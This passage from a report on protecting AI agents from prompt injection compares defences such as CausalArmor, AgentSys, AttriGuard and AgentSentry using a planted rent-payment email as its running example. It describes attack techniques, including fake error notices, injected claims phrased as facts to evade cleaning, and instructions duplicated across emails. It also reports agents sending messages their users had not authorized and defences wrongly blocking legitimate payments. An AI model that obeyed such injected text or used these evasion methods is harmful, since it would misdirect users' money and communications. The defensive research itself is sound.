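Looking for overlap works less well when contamination makes an agent leave something out. If a note planted in an email leads the agent to drop a good plumber from its shortlist, the shortlist contains nothing from the note. A list written before the agent read the email would reveal the omission, but the agent may not have known of any plumbers until then.

The operator could also ask the agent whether the note affected it, but the answer is weak evidence. The model chose its action $A_t$ from the context $H_t$. If the operator then asks a question $Q$, the model produces its explanation $E_t$ from the same context with the action and the question added:

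$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad E_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t, A_t, Q)$$

The note is part of $H_t$, so it can influence both. A model that has accepted account B as the landlord's will probably describe the payment as ordinary rent. An attacker can also prepare the answer in advance, for instance by adding to the note that the user has already approved the change. The answer can be wrong even without deception by the model, because an explanation that fits the transcript may not describe the computation that led to the payment.

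An operator should weigh an agent's denial by how often clean and contaminated agents each deny being affected. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of clean agents and 90% of contaminated ones deny it, and that the operator starts with a 50% chance that the agent is contaminated. A denial lowers that chance only to about 48%. An admission raises it to about 83%, because contaminated agents are five times as likely as clean ones to say they were affected. So it may be worth asking, but only an admission should change the operator's estimate much.

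This argument is based on how models generate text, and the true rates may be quite different. Wang's self-check experiments support the argument, though. Checks in the contaminated context had mixed results, while checks in a separate, clean context reduced contamination in all eight models tested.

### Reasoning that outlives the note

If an operator deletes a planted email from the context and lets the agent continue, any conclusions the model has already written down from it remain. For example, the model may have written, "The landlord has moved to account B, so I will pay the rent there." That sentence is now part of the agent's own reasoning, with no sign that the claim came from a stranger, and the model reads it again before choosing the next action.

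Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, propose a defence that removes such reasoning:

1. When the agent proposes a consequential action, such as sending a message, the system estimates whether any piece of untrusted text contributed more to it than the user's request did. If none did, the action goes ahead.
2. Otherwise, a second model rewrites the responsible text, removing instructions and keeping facts.
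3. Ordinary software replaces everything the agent wrote after the first such text with a placeholder saying that the reasoning has been redacted.
4. The agent chooses its action again.

The researchers ran the system with and without the third step, masking, to measure its effect. They used AgentDojo's standard attack and two new ones, a fake notice that content was locked until the agent performed a task and a fake error message with a recommended action. Averaged over all the models and attacks, 1.75% of attacks succeeded without masking and 0.29% with it. Masking stopped about five in six of the attacks that survived the rewriting. It did not reduce the share of tasks the agents completed when they were not under attack, which was 75.1% with masking and 74.6% without.

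This is good evidence that leftover reasoning can revive an attack after the original text is gone. The absolute effect is small because the rewriting had already stopped most attacks. The averages also don't show whether a few models or attacks account for most of the difference.

Kim and colleagues also prove a bound that helps explain why masking matters. Take the rewritten text out of the context, and suppose that the model is still at least $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to choose the right action as any particular harmful one. Suppose also that putting the rewritten text back multiplies this advantage by at least $e^{\gamma}$. The right action's probability cannot exceed 1, so each harmful action has a probability of at most $e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$. Adding this up over $M$ harmful actions and $T$ steps gives

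$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T M e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

With ten steps and five harmful actions, a combined margin of 10 limits the attacker's chance of success to about 0.2%, but a margin of 5 only limits it to 34%. Contaminated reasoning reduces $\beta$ because it still pushes the agent towards the harmful action after the untrusted text has gone. If it makes the harmful action the more likely one, $\beta$ is negative and the bound's assumption fails. The assumption about $\gamma$ is also strong, since harmless text may not favour the right action. The researchers did not measure either margin directly.

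Masking excludes all of the agent's later reasoning, which *Slough* forbids for testimony. Excluding everything is easier to justify for an agent because the model can write its reasoning again, while a court that excludes all of a witness's testimony may have no replacement. To preserve a record of what went wrong, the operator should keep the original reasoning in a log that the agent cannot read.

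The rewriting step could fail in the rent example because it is designed to keep facts, and the planted note may contain only a false statement that rent now goes to account B. If the rewrite keeps that statement, the agent could reach the same conclusion again, even with its earlier reasoning removed from the context.

### Giving the reading to someone else

Another remedy is to keep the main agent from reading the note at all. Courts have considered a similar safeguard for prosecutors. As the D.C. Circuit noted in *North*, another appeals court had suggested in 1989 that prosecutors set up a wall before any retrial to keep compelled testimony from shaping their strategy.

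Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, build such a wall between a main agent and short-lived worker agents:

1. Before calling a tool, the main agent specifies what it wants back, for instance a plumber's name and telephone number, both as text. It has to do this before it sees any of the tool's output.
2. A worker reads the output in a separate context. It does not receive the user's request or the main agent's history.
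3. The worker returns a small structured object with the requested fields. The main agent never sees the rest, and the worker's context is thrown away.
4. If the worker wants to call another tool that could change something, a validator decides whether to allow it. The validator is a language model that sees the user's request and a list of tool calls, but none of the tools' output.

Fides and CaMeL also use an isolated model, but they normally hide its answer from the planner. Here, the main agent reads the answer and can adjust its plan, which makes the system more flexible but lets some untrusted text reach the agent.

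The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini and then removed parts of it:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66 | 63.54 |
| Full system | 0.78 | 64.36 |
| Separate workers only | 2.19 | 56.10 |
| Validator and cleaning, no separate workers | 8.62 | 62.49 |
| Separate workers, all tool output cleaned | 0.18 | 50.85 |

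Separate workers alone stopped most of the attacks. Cleaning every tool result stopped nearly all the rest but also removed information the agent needed. The full system cleans a result only after the validator rejects a call, and it completed about as many tasks as the undefended agent. On a second benchmark, ASB, 4.25% of attacks succeeded against the full system. These figures, especially those for task completion, may differ for current agents.

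Wen and colleagues argue that isolation works because without it, a planted instruction has a new chance to influence the model at every step. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the instruction arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth. This fits their explanation, but an early instruction also leaves the agent more time to carry out the attack, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

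The wall limits how much information can pass from a stranger's text to the main agent, but the answers can still be false, as with CaMeL's quarantined model. A worker asked for the landlord's current account number may return account B in the correct format. A field that accepts any text can also contain an instruction. The software checks only that the reply is a valid structured object, so it doesn't enforce even the list of fields the worker is supposed to follow. The validator checks only the workers' calls, so it would not examine a rent payment that the main agent made using the false number.

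In the rent example, the main agent can avoid this problem by never asking for the landlord's account, since the user has already supplied it. The main agent asks the worker about a plumber instead.

### Starting again from a clean context

After an agent has read the note, the operator can still restart the agent without it. In *Allen*, the Second Circuit saw no point in sending the case back for another hearing on the taint, partly because Robson had reviewed important parts of the compelled testimony again during the first hearing, which was meant to find out how that testimony had affected him.

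Unlike a human witness, a language model can return to the state it was in before it read a note, because reading the note leaves its weights unchanged. The odds of each next action depend only on the context $H_t$. If a new context contains the user's request and nothing derived from the note, those odds are the same as if the note had never arrived.

The new context is clean only if it excludes any memory entry or summary that the old session produced after reading the note. The safest material to keep is whatever existed before then, starting with the user's own messages.

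Restarting also has drawbacks. An agent that read the note at step 3 of a 40-step run may have to repeat up to 37 steps. Some steps are dangerous to repeat, since an agent with no record of having paid the rent may pay it again. The operator should therefore give the new run a list of completed payments, taken from the bank's records and not from the old agent's notes.

If the new run searches the inbox, it will find the same note. A restart therefore works best together with a separate reader, and *AgentSys* combines the two on a small scale. When the validator rejects a worker's call, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the tool's output, and the worker starts again on the cleaned version. After a set number of failures, the worker returns an error. Cleaning and restarting mostly helped the agent complete legitimate tasks. Without them, the share of tasks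 completed fell from 64.4% to 57.7%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.78% to 1.54%.

For the choice between two plumbers, the operator could discard the first answer and start a new run from the user's request. A worker would read the emails and return only each plumber's name, price and earliest date. The worker could pass on the note about the rent only by putting it in one of the text fields, and a program can largely prevent that by accepting only a number for the price, a calendar date and a short name.

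## Would the agent have taken the same action anyway?

An operator can often check whether the planted note mattered by restarting the agent without it. If the new run chooses the same plumber, the note probably made no difference, and the operator can keep the original booking. Courts reason in a similar way under the doctrine of inevitable discovery, which admits unlawfully obtained evidence if the police would have found it lawfully anyway, although a judge has to imagine what would have happened.

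### The search that stopped short

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Nix v. Williams* (1984). As the opinion on Justia recounts, ten-year-old Pamela Powers disappeared from a YMCA in Des Moines, Iowa, on Christmas Eve 1968. Robert Williams surrendered to police in Davenport, and officers promised his lawyer that they would drive him back to Des Moines without questioning him. On the way, a detective told Williams that snow was coming and that the girl's parents deserved a Christian burial for her, and Williams led the officers to her body. The Court later held that the detective had violated Williams's right to a lawyer. At a second trial, prosecutors left out what Williams had said but used evidence from the body.

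Prosecutors argued that a search already under way would have found the body. Two hundred volunteers had been searching westward that day, checking ditches, culverts and abandoned farm buildings. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the agent in charge testified that he had divided maps of two counties into grids and had a map of the next county, where the body lay, ready to divide in the same way. The officers suspended the search at 3 p.m., after Williams began to cooperate. One team was then two and a half miles from the body, which was beside a culvert. According to the testimony, the volunteers would have needed another three to five hours to find it. The weather was freezing, so the body would have been in essentially the same condition.

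The Court admitted the evidence. It required the prosecution to prove that inevitable discovery was more likely than not (a preponderance of the evidence), but not that the police had acted in good faith. In this respect the doctrine suits agents better than attenuation does, because the only issue is what would have happened without the note, and the attacker's intentions don't matter.

Williams objected that the claim about where the search would have gone was a "post hoc rationalization". Justice Brennan, in a dissent that Justice Marshall joined, accepted the inevitable discovery doctrine but wanted it to require "clear and convincing evidence", as Smith notes. Under the independent source doctrine, a court finds that the police did obtain the evidence lawfully, while under inevitable discovery it finds only that they would have. Brennan argued that this hypothetical finding "differs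 in kind" from a factual one and calls for a heavier burden of proof (*Nix v. Williams*, on Cetient).

In later cases, the outcome depended on the evidence that the police would have found the item anyway. UNC School of Government's *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule* describes a 1992 case in which officers found a pawn shop's receipt for a pistol during an illegal search and then got a copy of it from the shop. North Carolina's highest court admitted the copy because a routine check of firearms records would have led the police to the shop anyway. In 2013, another North Carolina court rejected the argument that the police would have found a defendant's laptop, because the state had offered no evidence for it.

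### Replaying one step

For an agent, a rerun can supply evidence of this kind. Its value depends on what the operator removes, what stays fixed, and which actions count as the same. AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues propose, checks each tool call before it runs:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, having read its full context.
2. A second language model rewrites the untrusted text to weaken its power to direct the agent.
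3. The agent's model receives the user's request, its own earlier actions exactly as they happened, and the rewritten text. It proposes a next action, which the system does not carry out.
4. The system compares the two proposals. If the original call has a match in the replay, it goes ahead. Otherwise the agent gets an empty result with a warning, and continues with the user's task.

The replay keeps the earlier actions fixed because an agent rarely plans a task the same way twice. If the replay started from the beginning, small, harmless differences would build up, and by step 20 the two runs might differ for reasons unrelated to any attack.

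The rewriting has three levels. Level 1 turns structured data, which can look like a tool call, into ordinary sentences. Level 2 also turns commands into reports, so "pay account B" might become "the text says account B should receive a payment". Level 3 also removes claims that an action is necessary. The system weakens the text instead of deleting it because an agent often needs the facts in an email, such as the amount of a bill.

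The original call fails if the replay contains no call to the same tool, and passes if the replay contains one with identical arguments. If only the arguments differ, another language model uses the user's request and both calls to decide whether the original still fits the task.

He et al. tested these choices on GPT-4.1-mini. 12.2% of attacks succeeded at level 1, and none succeeded at levels 2 and 3. The agent completed 70.6% of tasks under the standard system, 64.7% when the arguments had to match exactly, and 61.8% when it always worked from the rewritten text. So the rewritten text is more useful for checking an action than for choosing one.

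The main tests on AgentDojo used four models and four fixed styles of attack. The attack success rate was 0%, and the share of tasks completed without an attack fell by about 3%. The defence used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about three times as long. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but it completed about 20% fewer tasks and used about five times as many tokens. The four models tested are now old, and the researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly handed the decision to untrusted text.

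A harder test ran AttriGuard at level 3 against an attacking program that had information on how the defence worked and which calls it blocked. The program was allowed 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the program succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against three other defences. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase its success against AttriGuard. The sample is small, though, so four successes in 61 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 16%.

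All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacking program had reduced its instruction to a hint that the site had more information. Visiting a website is a plausible step in many tasks, so the agent did it in the replay too.

### Removing one source at a time

AttriGuard weakens all the untrusted text together, so its result does not show which email was responsible. CausalArmor, from Kim and colleagues, tests each source separately. Let $C$ be the context, $Y$ the proposed action and $X$ one piece of the context, such as an email or the user's request. The score for $X$ is

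$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

where $C \setminus X$ is the context with $X$ removed. A high score means that the model would be much less likely to choose the action without $X$. The system divides each score by the length of the action and, at the standard setting, flags any untrusted text that scores higher than the user's request.

This method never reruns the agent. Companies that sell access to models often don't reveal the probabilities it needs, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, estimates them. The method therefore assumes that the small model responds to the text much as the agent's own model does. The small model can score every version of the context in one batch, which saves time. When Kim and colleagues tried different small models, those with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks, but smaller ones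 missed more.

CausalArmor was also tested on DoomArena, a benchmark in which an attacking model reads the agent's conversation with a shopper and alters the shop's product catalogue based on what it reads. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the defence cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. Task completion without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and the agent took 38% longer.

### Changing the request as well as the text

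Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, vary both the user's request and the untrusted text. Each time a tool returns something, their system can compare the agent's next action under four conditions:

| Condition | In place of the user's request | Untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The request itself | As received |
| Probe | A fixed question about the text | As received |
| Cleaned probe | The same fixed question | Commands removed |
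| Cleaned original | The request itself | Commands removed |

The model answers the fixed question of whether the text is meant to direct the agent and, if so, which words do this and what action they would cause. Ordinary software then removes those words. If the agent no longer proposes its action when only those words are removed and the request stays the same, the words probably caused it. The probe conditions check that removing the words also removes the action the text was meant to cause.

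The system raises an alarm when both comparisons point to the text. It also checks for a trend over three successive tool results, and for later actions that match something the text called for earlier. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text. In one set of office tasks under attack, the agent completed 92.3% of the tasks with this approach and 55.4% when the system stopped at each alarm.

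One of their examples shows why exposure alone is a poor reason to block an action. A user asked the agent to schedule a lunch. The agent read a calendar entry containing an instruction to read the user's unread email and forward it to an attacker. The agent's next two actions were to look up a contact and create the lunch event. It chose both again after the system removed the instruction, so the system allowed them. The agent then tried to open the unread email. It did not try this with the instruction removed, so the system blocked the action, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch.

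None of the 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded on any of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested, though the true success rate for each model could still be as high as about 0.4%. The defence roughly doubled the running time. The researchers also ran the other two systems on the same tests and got worse results than those systems' designers had reported. The ranges in the table below cover GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. The last row comes from a separate set of longer tasks, in which attacks were often delayed or spread across several sources.

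| Result | AttriGuard | CausalArmor | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 1.5–7.3% | 12.0–13.0% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks in which the defence intervened | 21–26% | 45–66% | 2–5% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 68–75% | 48–56% | 72–82% |
| Successful attacks in 96 longer tasks | 71 | 37 | 11 |

Researchers have less reason to tune rival systems well, and the models and some of the attacks differed from those in the original papers. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume a 0% result will carry over to another agent. AgentSentry's own result was also weaker on the longer tasks, where about 11% of attacks succeeded.

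### How likely is it that the note was necessary?

A single replay gives a yes or no, but a model may act differently each time it runs. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the agent takes an action with the note in its context, and $p_0$ the chance without it. Once the agent has taken the action, the operator wants to know how likely it is that the agent would not have done so without the note. Statisticians call this the probability of necessity, and it satisfies

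$$\Pr(\text{the note was necessary} \mid \text{the agent acted}) \ge \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

To see why, imagine many pairs of runs that are identical except that only one run in each pair contains the note. The agent acts with the note in a share $p_1$ of the pairs and without it in a share $p_0$. Even if every action without the note falls in a pair where the agent also acted with it, the agent acted only because of the note in a share $p_1 - p_0$ of the pairs. Dividing by $p_1$ gives the share among pairs where the agent acted with the note. The result is a minimum because $p_1$ and $p_0$ don't determine how often the agent acts in both runs of a pair.

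The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the agent takes an action 95% of the time with the note and 90% without it. The chance that the note was necessary is at least

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.90}{0.95} \approx 5\%$$

It is also at most about 11%, because the agent fails to act without the note in only 10% of pairs. The agent would very probably have taken this action anyway, which should satisfy even Brennan's standard. If the figures are 90% with the note and 5% without, the minimum becomes

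$$\frac{0.90 - 0.05}{0.90} \approx 94\%$$

This action would fail even the majority's lower standard.

The calculation also helps interpret the scores in these defences. Before CausalArmor adjusts for length, its score for the note is $\log p_1 - \log p_0$, and He and colleagues define the "control effect" of untrusted text in a similar way. If the score $\Delta$ is positive, the chance that the note was necessary is at least $1 - e^{-\Delta}$. A score of 0.05 gives a minimum of about 5%, and a score of 2.9 gives a minimum of about 94%.

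An operator who cannot see these probabilities can estimate $p_0$ by running the step several times without the note. One possible rule is to keep the action if it recurs in most of these runs. The table shows how often this rule would give the wrong result in the two illustrative cases.

| Replays without the note | Rejects the action when $p_0$ is 0.90 | Keeps the action when $p_0$ is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
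| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Five replays are enough to tell these cases apart, but detecting a smaller effect takes far more. If the agent's true rate of taking the action is 95% with the note and 90% without it, the operator would need about 430 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This is seldom worth doing, since the agent would probably have acted anyway.

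For a large payment, the operator might require the action to recur in all five replays. This is closer to Brennan's standard, but if $p_0$ is 0.90, a legitimate payment would fail the test about 41% of the time and go to the user for confirmation.

### When a replay gives the wrong answer

AttriGuard and AgentSentry normally use one replay for each condition, with the model set to choose its most likely output. This reduces randomness, but He et al. still saw some variation between runs, which they attribute mainly to the companies that host the models. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each legitimate call had a 99% chance of passing its replay, independently of the others, 83% of tasks with 18 calls would finish without a false alarm. This may help explain one of AttriGuard's weaker results. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of travel tasks completed fell by roughly 20%, and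 some of those tasks needed as many as 18 calls.

Testing sources one at a time also fails when two sources are each enough to cause the action. Suppose the attacker sends the note about account B in two separate emails. If the operator removes one, the agent still reads the other and pays account B. The test would therefore clear both emails, although together they caused the payment. CausalArmor has this weakness in principle. Kim and colleagues expect that attackers would find it hard to split an instruction across several texts so that none stood out, but sending two complete copies is easy. They suggest that future systems could test groups of texts.

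Testing every group soon becomes impractical, since ten emails can form 1,023 groups. AttriGuard avoids the problem by weakening all the untrusted text at once. An operator who also wants to know which email was responsible could remove all ten, then test each one by itself. This adds ten conditions and identifies any email that is enough on its own to cause the action, but it misses an instruction split between two emails.

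Holding the earlier steps fixed can hide contamination too. AttriGuard replays the agent's earlier responses word for word, so reasoning based on the note can make the payment recur even after the note is removed. Kim and colleagues' masking would remove that reasoning. The operator could also start the replay just before the agent read the note. The two runs might then take different steps, so the operator would have to compare their results, such as who received the rent, rather than their individual calls.

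The operator also has to decide when two actions are the same. The judges in *Nix* cared whether the volunteers would have found the body in essentially the same condition. A replay that pays the rent to account A doesn't support a payment to account B, although both use the same tool. But a replay that labels the payment "May rent" instead of "Rent for May" should count as a match. AgentSentry requires every argument to match apart from formatting, while AttriGuard lets a language model judge any differences. For payments, it would be safer to require an exact match on the payee and the amount and allow some variation in the description.

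False statements are harder to handle, because both systems try to weaken or remove commands while keeping facts. Zhang and colleagues designed attacks against AgentSentry, 19 of which worked on an undefended agent. Two of those also got past AgentSentry, and both presented the attacker's chosen recipient as an ordinary fact. The cleaned text was the same as the original because there was no command to remove, and the agent took the same action with both.

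### Replaying the two rent payments

To test the payment to account A, the operator can delete everything the inbox search returned and run the step again. The agent would almost certainly still make the payment, because the user's request to send the rent to account A remains. If the note sometimes diverts the rent to account B, the payment to A is more likely without the note than with it, so the minimum chance that the note was necessary for that payment is zero. The payment passes if the amount is also the same in the replay. The user's request had already cleared account A as the payee, so the replay mainly adds a check on whether the agent would have acted at all.

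The payment to account B fails this test. Once the operator removes the note and everything derived from it, B's account number appears nowhere in the context, and a model has practically no chance of guessing it. $p_0$ is therefore close to zero, and the payment almost certainly depended on the note. One replay would normally be enough to show this. An honest note would give the same result, so the replay doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to ask the user about account B.

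This result depends on deleting the note completely. If the note only states that rent now goes to account B, AttriGuard's rewriting would probably keep the statement. The replay might then pay account B too, and AttriGuard would allow the payment because the two calls matched. AgentSentry might also raise no alarm, because its fixed question includes an instruction not to treat a plain factual claim as an attempt to take control. CausalArmor does delete the note before scoring the payment, but it then compares the note's score with the user request's score. The payment depended on both, since the agent would have had no reason to pay rent without the request. It is therefore hard to predict which would score higher.

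Deletion works well here because the user had already supplied the correct account. It works badly for the plumber's deposit because the deleted search results also include the agency's genuine email. The deposit would be missing from the replay even though the user had sent the agent to find that email.

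## Does influence from untrusted text make an action unauthorized?

Neither the plumber's deposit nor the rent payment to account B recurs in a replay without the inbox search. The user sent the agent to the agency for a plumber, but did not ask anyone where the rent should go. A replay can show that an email influenced a payment, but not whether that influence was improper. American courts also treat these as separate questions when they decide whether to suppress evidence.

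### What courts require besides causation

In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), the US Supreme Court asked whether the police had exploited their violation to get the evidence. It did not apply a "but-for" test, which would suppress anything the police would not have found without the violation. The prosecutor had admitted that the agents would not have found the heroin without help from Toy, one of the defendants. Toy could keep the heroin out of the case against him. Wong Sun could not, even though the agents had found it through the same chain of events, because they had not invaded Wong Sun's privacy when they took it from Johnny Yee.

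In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), the US Supreme Court considered more than causation when deciding whether to exclude evidence. Detroit police had a warrant to search Booker Hudson's home for drugs and guns. The law required them to announce themselves and give him a chance to open the door, but they waited only three to five seconds before walking in. They found cocaine in his pocket and a loaded gun in his chair. Michigan conceded that the police had broken the rule, but the Court voted five to four to admit the evidence.

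Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that the early entry had not caused the discovery, since the police would have carried out the search anyway. Even if it had, suppression would require more than but-for causation, because it must also serve the interest that the broken rule protects. The rule about announcing protects residents from violence and their doors from damage. It also protects their dignity, for instance by giving them time to dress. It doesn't protect an interest in hiding things that a warrant lets the police look for.

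*The Exclusionary Rule and Causation*, a law review article on the decision, describes the conventional view of these two requirements, which treats but-for causation as a question of fact and the choice of which causes should count as a question of policy. A replay helps answer only the factual question. For an agent, the policy question depends on what the ban on planted instructions protects, and a reasonable answer is the user's right to decide what the agent does. By that standard, the note about account B is improper because it replaces the user's choice of payee, but the agency's email is not, because it supplies something the user sent the agent to find.

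Another legal distinction is less useful here. *Fruit of the Poisonous Tree*, part of a guide for prosecutors from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, discusses illegal searches that reveal a different crime. If the search only gave officers a reason to investigate the suspect, the later investigation usually counts as an intervening act, but a court may exclude evidence that the search led them to directly. An agent that looks up the landlord's website because of a planted note has done little harm, but if a fake reminder only prompts it to pay the rent a second time, the attacker has already succeeded.

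### How the deposit can look like an attack

The designers of the replay defences recognise that honest emails influence agents. Kim and colleagues assume that in ordinary use, the user's request still supports a consequential action more than any piece of untrusted text does. If $Y^*$ is the action the user wants, $U$ the user's request and $S$ any untrusted text, the assumption is

$$\Delta_U(Y^*) > \max_S \Delta_S(Y^*)$$

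where $\Delta$ is CausalArmor's score for how much a text contributed to the action.

The deposit may not satisfy this. Suppose the agent is almost certain to make the payment when it has both the user's request and the agency's email. Without the email, it would have to guess an eight-digit account number, with a one in 100 million chance of being right, so the email's score is about 18. If the agent would make the same payment once in a thousand runs without the user's request, the request's score is about 7. These numbers are invented, but they show how an honest email can score higher than the request because it contains a number the agent would be very unlikely to guess.

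A false alarm of this kind would not necessarily block the deposit. CausalArmor keeps the facts when it rewrites an email, so the agent would probably still pay the plumber after a short delay.

He et al. make a similar assumption for AttriGuard, in which the request drives the action and outside text mainly supplies facts and arguments. They exclude decisions that the user hands over entirely to text an attacker can edit, and it is unclear whether the deposit is one of these. A forged account number is outside the defence's scope if the user meant to accept whatever number the email gave, but it is an attack the defence should stop if the user delegated only the choice of plumber, and the user probably never considered which they meant.

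### Changing only where a value comes from

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores like CausalArmor's change with a harmless change in the source of information. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version, the user provides Alice's account number, and in the other, the agent gets the same number from a legitimate banking tool. The user's permission, the payment and its effect are the same in both.

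They built 24 such cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a Slack workspace and adding someone to a calendar event. For each case they also wrote an unauthorized version that used the same tool but changed something the user had decided, for example by sending the money to Mallory instead of Alice. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, scored how much the user's request supported the action compared with the outside text. A lower score made the action look more like an attack.

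| Result | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that looked more like an attack when a tool supplied the value | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average drop in score from that harmless change | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Average further drop when the action became unauthorized | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Cases in which the harmless change had the larger effect | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The score measured influence correctly. When the account number moved from the request to the tool result, support moved with it, and that one value accounted for 99.7% of the change with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma. Unauthorized actions also scored lower on average, so the score contains some information about attacks. But the harmless change lowered the score more than the loss of authorization did, by an average of 0.65 with Llama (95% interval 0.45 to 0.86) and 0.50 with Gemma (0.18 to 0.82).

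No cut-off on the score cleanly separated authorized from unauthorized actions. When Ahad and colleagues set the cut-off low enough to flag no authorized actions, the score caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. Higher cut-offs caught more but also flagged authorized actions.

The cases are artificial, and the researchers designed them so that they could change only the source. They also supplied the unauthorized actions that the scoring models evaluated, so no agent had chosen them. CausalArmor's code was unavailable, so they rebuilt its score from the published description. The results therefore apply to this kind of score more than to CausalArmor itself, and they don't show how often real users would see a false alarm.

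But ordinary tasks show the same tendency. Across 29 consequential actions from harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request was the stronger influence in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the needed value, and in 16.7% of cases where the agent had to look it up. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points. The rebuilt defence also intervened in 18 of 26 harmless decisions. Each intervention added about 2.4 seconds but did not necessarily stop the task.

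Ahad and colleagues cite Agent-Sentry (a different system from AgentSentry), a defence whose designers also found that when users delegate a lot, every argument of a harmless action may come from untrusted text, just as in an attack.

### What the defences did with the signal

AttriGuard doesn't use a single score, so Ahad and colleagues tested it separately. They ran each of the 24 cases ten times with an authorized action and ten times with an unauthorized one. AttriGuard blocked 113 of 240 authorized actions (47.1%) and 87 of 240 unauthorized ones (36.3%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from a block rate 36.3 points lower for unauthorized actions to one 14.6 points higher. The test therefore doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks unauthorized actions less often, but it also provides no evidence that AttriGuard could distinguish them from authorized ones overall.

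The reason is the order of AttriGuard's checks. Its language-model reviewer blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls it saw and 66% of the authorized ones. But 138 of the 240 unauthorized calls, and 70 of the authorized ones, never reached the reviewer because the replay had proposed exactly the same call. The researchers could not establish why the replay reproduced so many unauthorized actions. One possibility is that the rewritten text still presented the wrong recipient as fact.

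They also tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that finds the most influential text and applies written rules to it. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions. In the rent example, the planted note conflicts with the user's instruction to pay account A, so a monitor that reacts to the conflict might stop the correct payment as well.

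AttriGuard performed better when judged on complete runs. The researchers ran 14 ordinary tasks five times each, with and without the defence, and included a text that conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorized result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The authorized result occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. So a defence that is poor at telling individual authorized actions from unauthorized ones can still prevent most of the harm, at least against one fixed text that was not adapted to the defence.

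AttriGuard stopped 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also stopped nine authorized proposals, and the agent recovered from none of those blocks. An agent wrongly stopped from paying the plumber may therefore never pay, and the user might not find out until the plumber fails to arrive.

The runs also exposed a fault in the version tested. After AttriGuard returned only empty results, the agent's next tool calls could skip the usual check. Of 168 consequential calls, 18 skipped it, and two of those carried out the unauthorized action. A small code change restored the check.

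### When a statement depends on its context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that defences misjudge cases like these because they check whether outside text contains an instruction. They propose judging an agent's actions by contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a clinic may send a patient's test results to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer.

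The norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and the condition under which it may flow. For an agent, that condition is mostly what the user has delegated. An attacker can succeed by faking any of these. The planted rent note misrepresents who sent it, and the travel-refund email may misrepresent the condition by claiming the department head's approval. Neither needs to contain a command, so a defence that screens for commands can miss both. A defence that blocks all outside claims also blocks true ones.

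Their experiments support part of this argument. In their paired emails, the user sometimes asked only for a summary and sometimes asked the agent to reply. SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, almost always replied when it should have. But when asked only for a summary, it also replied to 88% of the emails that claimed authority and 85% of the neutral ones, compared with 54% and 50% for ordinary Llama. The training had evidently not taught the model to respect the limits of a request. This result covers one older model and is weak evidence about designs such as CaMeL, which enforce the separation in software.

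An agent can also treat permission for one action as permission for another. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the agent to do an internal task that the user had authorized and to send a message to an outside contact that the user had not authorized. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. The agency's genuine email could cause the same problem if it recommended a plumber and also asked for an overdue fee. The user's request covers the plumber but not the fee, even though both come from the same honest sender.

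The paper's most general claim is that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some proper actions. The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. The agent must act with the same probability $p$ in both, so

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) + \Pr(\text{proper action blocked}) = p + (1-p) = 1$$

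A more cautious agent only trades one error for the other, acting on fewer forged notices but ignoring more genuine ones. This matches Fei and colleagues' bound for an attacker who imitates a genuine notice perfectly.

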